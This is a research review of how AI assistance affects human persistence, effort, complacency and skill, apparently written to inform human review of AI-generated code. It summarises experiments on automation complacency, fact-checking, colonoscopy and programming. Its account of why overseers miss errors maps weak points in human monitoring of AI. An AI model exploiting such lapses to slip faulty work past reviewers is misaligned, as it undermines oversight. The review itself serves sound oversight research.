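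The other explanation is that people learn what they are capable of by struggling with problems and sometimes solving them. Someone who always has help misses that experience and may give up on a problem they could have solved. In the model, such a person would underestimate how quickly they could find an answer.

The skip rates fit both explanations equally well. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers who went without language models for four days, offers some evidence that roughly fits the explanation about time. The workers often underestimated how long tasks would take without a model, apparently because they had not realised how much the AI had been speeding them up. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that AI use caused the misjudgement.

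The self-knowledge explanation accounts for the extra skipping only if people underestimate their own ability. But *The generative paradox* (2026) describes two studies of logical reasoning by Fernandes and colleagues in which people working with AI substantially overestimated their own performance. Overconfident people should try more problems, at least until the first one goes badly. Maier and colleagues asked people to predict their scores before the test and found no significant differences between groups in the accuracy of those predictions. The explanation could still be right, because people may be overconfident while they have the AI and become discouraged when it is taken away.

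The two explanations also suggest different remedies, and trying them could test the explanations. If people persist less because their sense of time has shifted, an assistant that takes a minute to reply should do less harm than one that replies at once. If they have lost track of what they can do, reminding them just before the test of the problems they solved alone should help.

### Boredom and motivation on the next task

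Skipping doesn't show how people felt about the work. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on that from four online experiments with 3,562 participants. The tasks were ordinary office work, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. According to Fortune (2025), some people used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both without AI.

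The AI improved the work it helped with. When people did the next task without it, their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) was 11% lower on average and their boredom was 20% higher, according to the researchers' account in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*. Motivation and boredom stayed about the same among people who had worked alone throughout.

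The researchers' explanation is that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the parts that make it interesting, and leaves people less involved. They also found that people felt less in control while working with the AI and regained that feeling when they worked alone again. A loss of control therefore can't easily explain the boredom, which appeared just as the feeling of control returned. The contrast between easy and hard work seems a better explanation, and it is close to the idea of a shifted sense of time.

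These results and the skip rates support each other, but they come from different people doing different tasks. Wu, Liu and colleagues measured how people felt, not whether they gave up, and many people finish tasks that bore them. Dewis and colleagues found that people whose minds wander tend to miss rare targets in visual search, so boredom could harm review work even if nobody stopped early.

Using AI doesn't always make people enjoy their work less. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it under supervision, some with AI and some without. The students who used AI reported enjoying the learning more, and they did better on tests taken without AI, both immediately and a week later. But they reported enjoying a task they did with AI, whereas people in the office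 experiments became bored on the next task, which they did without it.

### Developers who would rather not work without AI

All of these experiments are short, and most use tasks that participants had no particular reason to care about. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes something similar among professionals working on their own projects. In August 2025 it began an experiment with 57 experienced open-source programmers. They listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

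By February 2026 METR had concluded that the results were unreliable, mainly because a growing number of programmers did not want to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without it. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

The comparison fits a shifted sense of how long work should take, but a person who takes a taxi across a city hasn't necessarily lost the will to walk. Another programmer said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. If those estimates are right, holding the tasks back was sensible. METR thinks the main reason was that programmers expected AI to save them more time than before. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed.

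The Next Web's headline, *Developers won't work without AI anymore*, overstates a recruitment problem as a general refusal. METR says the problem seems to have affected a minority of developers and a minority of tasks.

It is hard to say how much time the AI saved. For the ten programmers who had also taken part in METR's earlier experiment, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR believes the true saving was probably larger, because people held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Its earlier study also found that programmers' own estimates of the time they save can be quite unreliable. Some of them may therefore have been avoiding unaided work that would not have taken much longer.

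Choosing not to start a task is also different from giving up on one. METR's closest evidence on giving up is that some programmers were less likely to finish a task they had submitted if they then had to do it without AI. One finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The programmers had the skill, the tasks were their own, and they were paid by the hour, so lack of ability and low stakes are less likely explanations than they are for the fractions. But they had been using AI for months, there was no comparison group that hadn't, and they knew they could do the same work faster once the experiment was over. In the diary study, too, some people without access to a language model abandoned tasks or put them off until they could use it again.

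A reviewer who has to judge a patch before seeing the AI's opinion is in a similar position, since AI help is only minutes away. They can't delay the review until then, but they can record a quick first judgement and wait for the AI to do the rest.

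## How effort falls while the AI's answer is on the screen

Few reviewers lose their AI help the way participants in the fractions experiments did, so how hard they look while they have it matters more. Experiments since the early 1990s have found that people often look less hard with help, but the drop varies widely and doesn't always lead to more mistakes.

### Watching automation that usually works

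The best-known early evidence comes from a simple flight simulation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand while also catching any malfunctions that an automated monitoring system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people did it very well, whatever the system's reliability.

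*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a closely matching experiment with 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. In the constant group, the system detected 14 of them for half the people and nine for the other half. In the variable group, it alternated between 14 and nine. Over two hours, the variable group came to catch more than 80% of the malfunctions the system missed, while the constant group's rate stayed low.

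Whether the constant system caught 14 of 16 malfunctions or nine made no detectable difference. The stopping model would not predict this, because people have much more reason to check a system that misses seven malfunctions than one that misses two. The researchers had expected steady performance to make people form an early view of the system and stop questioning it. If they are right, a reviewer could become complacent about a steadily mediocre AI. But the subgroups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

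The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group's detection improved but stayed below the variable group's. This looks like a carry-over effect, but the experiment had no comparison group that had never used automation. Another experiment in the same report did. In that one, people who alternated between ten minutes of automation and ten minutes of manual work did about as well when they returned to manual work as people who had never had the automation. But each group had only six people, too few to rule out an effect as small as the one Liu and colleagues found.

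In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that practice alone doesn't cure it. They also conclude that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In the stopping model, a more accurate AI gives people less reason to check. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, sets out a model in which this can lead to worse decisions. A person can either rely on the AI's assessment or make the effort to find out the right answer for certain. They make that effort only when the assessment leaves them unsure enough. A better AI leaves them unsure less often, so they check less and miss more of the mistakes it still makes.

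Suppose half of all job candidates are suitable and the effort of checking offsets a fifth of the value of a right decision. The model then predicts that 1.4% of decisions will be wrong with an AI that would be right 65% of the time on its own, and 4.0% with one that would be right 75% of the time. The figure falls to 2.2% with an AI that would be right 94% of the time, because there are fewer mistakes to miss. The model exaggerates the value of checking because it assumes that anyone who checks is always right.

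Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so there was a correct answer for each. Some recruiters had no AI. The rest had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was. Recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and the remaining 32 counted towards the results. They earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

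| AI's own accuracy | Seconds per application | Recruiters' correct decisions | Decisions that matched the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20.2 | 72.3% | n/a |
| About 75% | 30.2 | 75.4% | 53% |
| About 85% | 18.8 | 74.4% | 74% |
| Over 99% | 18.8 | 84.8% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent nearly 40% less time than those with the 75% AI. They spent only 1.4 seconds less than recruiters who had no AI, a difference that could be chance, so the 40% gap doesn't measure how much effort AI removes. The clearest effect was that people given a visibly weaker AI worked longer. How often recruiters clicked to uncover more information about an applicant did not differ significantly between the groups.

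The evidence on accuracy is weaker still, although the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls it a clear and striking result that recruiters with the 75% AI outperformed those with the 85% AI. The two groups' decisions differed in accuracy by one percentage point, well within chance (p = 0.52). A larger difference appears only on a scale that also counts how confident recruiters were, and it is borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, also points out that, besides giving the accuracy figures, the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well", so the wording may have caused some of the effect. Collins is more optimistic that the result on time would replicate.

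"Asleep" is also an odd description of the recruiters with the 85% AI. Collins notes that they would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, and that overriding the AI lowered their accuracy by about ten points. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong rejected 15% of its advice. Recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time, so they would have agreed with a perfect AI that often without seeing its advice. Seeing the advice raised agreement by only 13 points.

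### Fact-checkers who relied on AI too little

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured effort crowd-out more directly and with far more people. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could look things up, and a link on each page led to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at $20 that rose with their accuracy.

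The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when the researchers ran the experiment in 2024, and it had no web access. Participants saw its estimate of how likely a statement was to be true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely were true. After each statement, participants learned whether it was true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's estimate in view. The researchers used the results to predict how best to divide the task between people and the AI. They then tested their predictions on about 2,000 new people, each of whom judged eight statements under each of five arrangements, in random order.

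Showing the estimate reduced effort. People said they had used an outside source for 69% of statements without the estimate and 63% with it. They clicked the search link for 42% of statements without it and 37% with it. Agarwal and colleagues put the fall in effort at 9% to 11%, though their figures for time show a fall of about 8%, from 48.3 seconds to 44.6.

Yet people who saw the estimate were more accurate:

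| Who decides | AI's estimate shown to people | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People | No | 68.9% |
| People | Yes | 72.3% |
| AI | n/a | 73.3% |
| AI where it is confident, people elsewhere | No | 74.7% |
| AI where it is confident, people elsewhere | Yes | 74.9% |

People saved effort mostly where the AI's estimate was informative. They spent 7.0 seconds less on statements that the AI rated more than 75% likely to be true, and 4.4 seconds less on those it rated below 25%. On statements rated between 25% and 75%, they saved about one second, which could be due to chance.

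The evidence people gathered for themselves hardly got worse. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people would have been right if they had relied on that evidence alone. Showing the AI's estimate lowered this accuracy by 0.1 percentage points overall, which is indistinguishable from zero. But it fell by 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated below 25%, so the lost effort made people's own evidence somewhat less accurate where they had strong reason to think a statement false.

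The bigger problem was that people gave the AI's estimates too little weight. Whenever an estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better on average by going along with it. People were most useful when the estimate was uncertain. At 50%, which gives no guidance, they were right 62% of the time. The best arrangement therefore let the AI decide the confident cases and left the others to people. An uncertain estimate doesn't tell people much, so showing it to them in those other cases added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance.

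People relied on the AI too little mainly because they were overconfident in their own evidence. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. These estimates depend on assumptions about how people combine evidence, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. An earlier study they cite found that professional radiologists distrusted the AI but weren't overconfident, so professional reviewers may rely on AI too little for a different reason.

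### Why this is not a collapse of effort

These results suggest that people keep thinking after an AI answer appears. The fact-checkers put in about a tenth less effort, mostly where the AI could help, and made fewer mistakes than without it. Some reduction in effort was also reasonable, because when a well-calibrated AI is confident, another minute of checking is likely to reveal less.

The conditions favoured good judgement, though. Participants had a genuine measure of the AI's uncertainty, immediate feedback and a reason to care about accuracy, whereas a coding agent usually just hands over a finished patch. The overall accuracy figures also don't show how often people corrected the AI when it was confident and wrong. Those errors most need a human overseer, and a reviewer who saves effort sensibly on average could still miss nearly all of them.

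People have less to add on this task when the AI is better. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. The model classified 86.4% of statements correctly on its own. If people made every decision with its estimates in front of them, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of statements between people and the model would leave 13.9% to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would be 86.7% accurate.

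Nobody ran a new experiment with people to get these figures. They are based on the assumption that people in 2026 would respond to a given probability as people did in 2024, even if it came from a much stronger model. The AI's true accuracy is probably higher than measured, because the researchers examined 20 of its apparent mistakes and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the data. An organisation might still want people to make the final decision, perhaps because it doesn't trust the AI's confidence on unfamiliar cases, but it could not justify that choice by accuracy on this task.

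### What people do when the AI is confidently wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied the situation that the fact-checking averages leave out. They gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

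Participants with a chatbot could choose whether to ask it about each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the rest, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 worked alone. The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether incentives and feedback would help. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out straight away whether they had been right. The others got no incentives or feedback.

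| Experiment | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 3, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

This is over-reliance in the strict sense. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using an AI for one step in reasoning that remains one's own. The people with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77% versus 65% on average), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

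In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer went along with it 80% of the time. This figure probably overstates how much they deferred, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of by themselves, and participants without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some people may have worked out the tempting answer and then asked the chatbot, which confirmed it. The comparison with people working alone is a better guide, and by that measure the chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

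According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave make the larger claim that AI is now a third mode of thinking, as influential as intuition and deliberation. The experiments don't establish this because they recorded only people's answers. Without a record of their reasoning, we can't tell how many people stopped thinking and how many thought about the puzzle and were persuaded by the AI.

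Even this chatbot helped on average. People who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without it. If people responded to advice the same way however often the chatbot was right, one that was right only 36% of the time would have left them solving as many puzzles as people without it. An organisation that tracked only average performance would see an improvement and might never notice the harm when the AI was wrong.

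Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but did not clearly make them more likely to follow the chatbot. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit cut accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it. Frequent users were still hurt most when the chatbot was wrong, solving 20% of those puzzles with unlimited time and 12% under the limit.

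In the third experiment, incentives and feedback together more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, from 20.0% to 42.3%. But people tried harder on everything, and they also became much better at solving puzzles alone. Compared with working alone, seeing a wrong answer from the AI lowered people's performance by about 12 points without incentives and feedback and by about 19 points with them. The figures without AI come from only one puzzle per person, so the drop may not really have grown, but there is no sign that it shrank.

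Because participants got the money and the feedback together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Feedback could have worked without extra motivation, since someone who learns that the chatbot got the last puzzle wrong has good reason to doubt it on the next one. Reviewers rarely get this kind of feedback when they miss a silent defect.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice are less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. The skip rate could therefore be low while the AI is present and rise once it is gone. If so, a low skip rate among assisted reviewers would be weak evidence of persistence, because they can always give the AI's answer without working on the problem.

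### Telling complacency from fatigue

A reviewer who glances at the two-hundredth change of the day and approves it may trust the AI too much, or may simply be tired. In the stopping model, complacency from the AI's track record lowers the reviewer's estimate of the chance of an error, while fatigue from the amount of work makes each minute of checking feel harder and may also slow the search. A tired reviewer should also do badly on cases without AI help and recover after a rest, whereas rest should not change how much a complacent reviewer trusts the AI.

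Fatigue alone can't explain the results from the flight simulation. Both groups did the same tasks for the same length of time, and they differed only in whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. The group whose automation varied in reliability got better at catching failures as the experiment went on.

A fall in time per case also doesn't necessarily mean that people are getting tired or careless. Dell'Acqua compared the first and second halves of the 32 applications that counted. Recruiters with the 75% AI took about 33 seconds per application in the first half and 28 in the second, but their accuracy did not fall. Recruiters without AI kept the same pace and became slightly more accurate. The fact-checkers also sped up with practice, with little effect on their accuracy. A manager who sees reviewers speed up over a morning would need to know how many errors they are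 catching before drawing any conclusion.

These experiments used short sessions and at most a few dozen decisions per person, so they can't show what happens to someone with hundreds of approvals a day. A better test would give reviewers queues of different lengths, keep the AI's accuracy the same, and include some cases without AI help. If reviewers with longer queues caught a smaller share of errors on both kinds of case, fatigue would be the likely cause. If they got worse only on the cases with AI help, complacency would be more likely, although tired people may also rely on the AI more.

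The two could easily reinforce each other, since complacency in the 1993 experiment appeared only when people also had to steer and manage fuel. A reviewer with a long queue and other work waiting is in a similar position, so cutting the workload might reduce complacency even if their trust in the AI didn't change.

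## What AI help does to the skills that checking needs

A reviewer who has grown used to AI help may miss an error because they have lost the ability to spot it, never learned how, or could spot it but don't look hard enough. More training would help in the first two cases but not the third.

To show that people have lost a skill, researchers need to test them over time, when they are motivated to do well, and compare them with similar people who carried on without AI. If performance recovers immediately when people are offered a bonus or warned that the case contains an error, they had not lost the skill. To show that people never acquired a skill, researchers can randomly assign novices to learn with or without AI, then test everyone without it, preferably weeks later.

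People's skills are hard to judge from the work they produce with AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that a programmer who uses AI to practise better and one who uses it to avoid practising can hand in the same work. Only a test without AI would tell them apart.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, which resembles reviewing in some ways. A doctor searches the lining of the bowel for adenomas (growths that can become cancer), usually without knowing whether there are any. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one.

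In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the system's introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence that AI had made clinicians worse at working without it.

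This was an observational study, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall in the detection rate. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients partly replaced the screening ones, so the doctors weren't necessarily busier, but the patients may have differed from earlier ones. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come. The detection rate with AI in the later period was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate without it, although that difference could be due to chance.

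Five of the 19 doctors account for most of the fall. The detection rate for these five, the only women in the group, dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of them seen by the women. The women's drop may be partly regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

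Even if the AI caused the fall, lost skill seems an unlikely explanation. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues try to rule out an ordinary drift over time by arguing that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months. But the same argument is a reason to doubt that a few months of using AI eroded those skills. They also suggest that people who come to rely on AI are less motivated and focused without it, which sounds more like not using a skill than losing it. A record of how long the doctors spent looking might have helped to settle the matter, but they had none.

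In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and focus more on the others. A doctor might scan each image less closely but take more care to expose the whole lining. This could be sensible while the AI is on but unwise when it is off.

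### What happened when the AI was taken away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 13 doctors in Norway. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a simpler measure than the adenoma detection rate.

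| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, a moderate fall, to about 23%, is still compatible with the data, but one as large as the Polish study estimated looks unlikely.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors probably still had their skills but may have been looking less hard because they were used to having help. But the AI hadn't improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to be affected.

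*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ke and colleagues use the term "never-skilling" for a failure to acquire basic competence during medical training. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors are relevant to this separate worry. They did better with AI but kept no clear benefit afterwards. Their last phase came about 17 months after their first, and one might expect that much practice to have improved their results. The study had no trainees without AI to compare them with, so it can't show whether AI held them back or they had already levelled off.

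Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. They reported that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but the study looked back at the records of only six doctors. Never-skilling is a reasonable concern in medicine, but neither study gives much evidence for or against it.

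### Programmers learning something new

The evidence from programming is better. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once, to complete two tasks with it. All of them had instructions and web search, and a random half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone spent up to 35 minutes on the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

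The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect size d is 0.74, but the sample was small, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group was not significantly faster.

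The type of question matters for oversight. The gap was largest on debugging, which means finding and diagnosing errors, and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median participant met three errors without AI and one with it. Their explanation is plausible, but they had not planned to compare question types, and the 14-question quiz had only a few questions of each type.

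Of the experiment's 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, although The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes the participants as mostly junior and presents the experiment as evidence about junior programmers. Their experience arguably makes the result more relevant to code review, because experienced reviewers also have to judge code that uses libraries they don't know.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

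| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

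The people who asked about concepts did about as well as those without AI. People who had the assistant do their debugging did worst, although they took the longest. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so stronger programmers may have asked better questions. Self-selection also affects a result from Wu and colleagues, whose participants later placed 3.42 puzzle items correctly per minute if they had asked for AI help and 3.86 if they hadn't.

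In *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, the blogger jenniferplusplus argues that the experiment's two groups aren't comparable, because the people without AI apparently lacked even the code completion that programmers normally have, and worked under more stress. Those disadvantages would normally lower a group's score, but this group scored higher. Struggling with poor tools might have taught them something, in which case some of the gap would be due to tools in general, not AI specifically. The blogger also objects that a quiz taken minutes after the task is a weak test of learning, which is a more serious problem because nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted a week.

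In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke accepts that people learn less when AI does the work, but points out that they may also get through more work. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task would learn as much overall by doing a third more tasks. That may suit an employer who wants working software, but it is less reassuring for review, because a reviewer has to understand the particular change in front of them.

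### Mathematics and chess

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of AI help for practising mathematics. The study involved nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Some used a plain chat interface to GPT-4. Others used an AI tutor that included input from teachers and gave hints without revealing the answer. A control group had only traditional materials such as textbooks.

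Students with the plain version solved 48% more practice problems than the control group but scored 17% worse on a later test without AI, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Students with the tutor solved 127% more than the control group and did about as well on the test, so the tutor avoided the harm but didn't improve learning. Ranking the groups by practice scores would have put the control group last, even though it roughly tied for the best test score.

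The tutor differed from the plain version in more than one way, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. A later chess experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani isolates a single feature. More than 200 members of chess clubs trained for 12 weeks on a custom app. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the app alerted all players when a position offered an especially good move, without saying what the move was. After they played, it told them whether they had found the move and, if not, showed it to them with an explanation. A randomly chosen half also had a button that revealed the best move before they played.

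Chess players who could press a button for AI help improved by 30%, while those without the button improved by 64%. Players with the button pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the last, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. They knew they were relying on it too much. Greater skill did not reduce the harm, but players who had spent more time on chess before the experiment were harmed less. The harm came from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. Help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference.

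Players with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said using it made the training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing less would have reduced the 64% gain to about 49%. On that rough assumption, more than half the gap comes from learning less per game.

Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap was still there when the researchers retested the players weeks after the training, but doesn't say how large it was. A brief reaction to losing the help is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though it could explain the extra skipping that Liu and colleagues found minutes after removing their assistant. The players with the button might have learned less about chess or formed a lasting habit of thinking less about hard positions. Every player had some AI help, so the experiment doesn't show whether either group would have done better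 with none.

### When practice with AI helps

Lira and colleagues (2025) found that AI can improve people's unaided writing. They had people practise writing cover letters, some with an AI tool and some without, and tested everyone without AI a day later. Those who had practised with AI improved more, despite putting in less effort. In a second experiment, people who only saw an AI-written letter, which they could not edit, did as well as those who had practised with the tool.

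Studies of teaching have found similar results. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people in which ChatGPT's help produced learning gains of 17% in mathematics, compared with 1.85% for no help. Riva and colleagues describe a trial by Kestin and colleagues in which 194 physics students learned more, in less time, from an AI tutor designed around active learning than from a class that used active learning. These trials show that AI can teach well when someone designs its help for teaching, but they are limited evidence about ordinary assistants used at work.

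But ordinary assistants can help too. Riva and colleagues report that the undergraduates who studied with off-the-shelf AI in Contractor and Reyes's experiment gained 0.27 standard deviations on tests taken without it. A week later, the gain was larger among students who had used AI to explain concepts than among those who had it write for them. In a 2023 experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, beginners who had used AI to write programs scored 66% when later modifying code by hand, compared with 58% for those who had never had the AI. That difference could be chance, but there is no sign of harm.

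Riva and colleagues describe two studies that followed professionals for months. In one, customer-support agents who had been working with an AI assistant kept part of their productivity gain when the assistant was unavailable. In the other, some of 133 patent lawyers had an AI drafting assistant for three months, and then all of them did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had been given the assistant did better than those who hadn't, while junior lawyers showed no average gain. Neither result suggests that using AI at work usually makes people worse at their jobs, though the junior lawyers seem to have learned less from it than the senior ones.

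### What separates harmful uses from helpful ones

The chess experiment gives the clearest evidence that people learn more when they make the first attempt themselves. Both groups saw the best move if they missed it, but the players who could also see it before trying to find it learned less. A reviewer who reads the AI's list of faults before reading the code is in a similar position to those players.

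The evidence is less clear on whether full answers are harmful in themselves. The mathematics students who could get full answers did worse than those who got hints, but the people who read a finished cover letter learned from it. One likely reason is that a good letter shows most of what a reader needs to know to write one, while the answer to a fractions problem shows little about how to reach it. Telling a reviewer that "line 40 is wrong" is more like giving the answer to the fractions problem. Explaining how the fault arises and which test would expose it might teach the reviewer something.

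Explanations seem to help, but the evidence is weaker. Programmers and students who asked for them did better than those who asked for finished work, but they chose what to ask for, so the explanations may not be what made the difference. None of these experiments made people explain the answer in their own words, which is more demanding than reading an explanation. Effort alone doesn't seem to be enough. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better than people who pasted it in.

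### Which of these skills a reviewer needs

Most of these experiments tested whether people could produce something, such as a solution, a chess move or a letter, while a reviewer has to judge existing work, often without knowing whether it contains an error. The two abilities probably overlap. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-rated advanced programmers caught far more silent defects than beginners. But nobody has shown that a person who learns less mathematics or chess because of AI also becomes worse at checking someone else's work.

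Colonoscopy is much closer to checking, since the doctor has to search for something that may not be there. But the adenoma detection rate doesn't measure how often doctors find adenomas in patients who have them, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctor missed. The patent lawyers' final task, marking up a document without AI, was also close to reviewing. On average, the lawyers who had used AI earlier did at least as well as those who hadn't.

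The debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz are the most relevant to code review. But people answering them know there is a bug to find, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether to keep looking, so the quiz could miss a loss of persistence altogether. The quiz also tested people who had used AI to write code. People who use AI to review code may get more practice at judging it, and human raters can improve with practice.

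In a direct test, a random half of the reviewers would use AI for several months, and then everyone would review the same code, containing planted errors, without AI. Some reviewers in each group could be told that a particular file contained an error. If the reviewers who had used AI did worse than the others without the warning but just as well with it, they would still have the skill, and more training would not fix the problem.

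## Whether assisted reviewers miss more hard errors

Putting in less effort weakens oversight only if people then miss errors they would otherwise have caught. There is less evidence on this than on effort, and it is mixed. In one large experiment, teams with AI help found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it, but the two groups did not clearly differ in the share of known errors they caught. In other studies, people who checked AI output missed many faults while feeling sure of their work. Those studies had no unaided group, so they can't show that AI help made people worse, but they do offer clues about why people miss errors. People might stop too soon, lack the skill, trust the AI too much, or be looking at evidence that doesn't show the fault.

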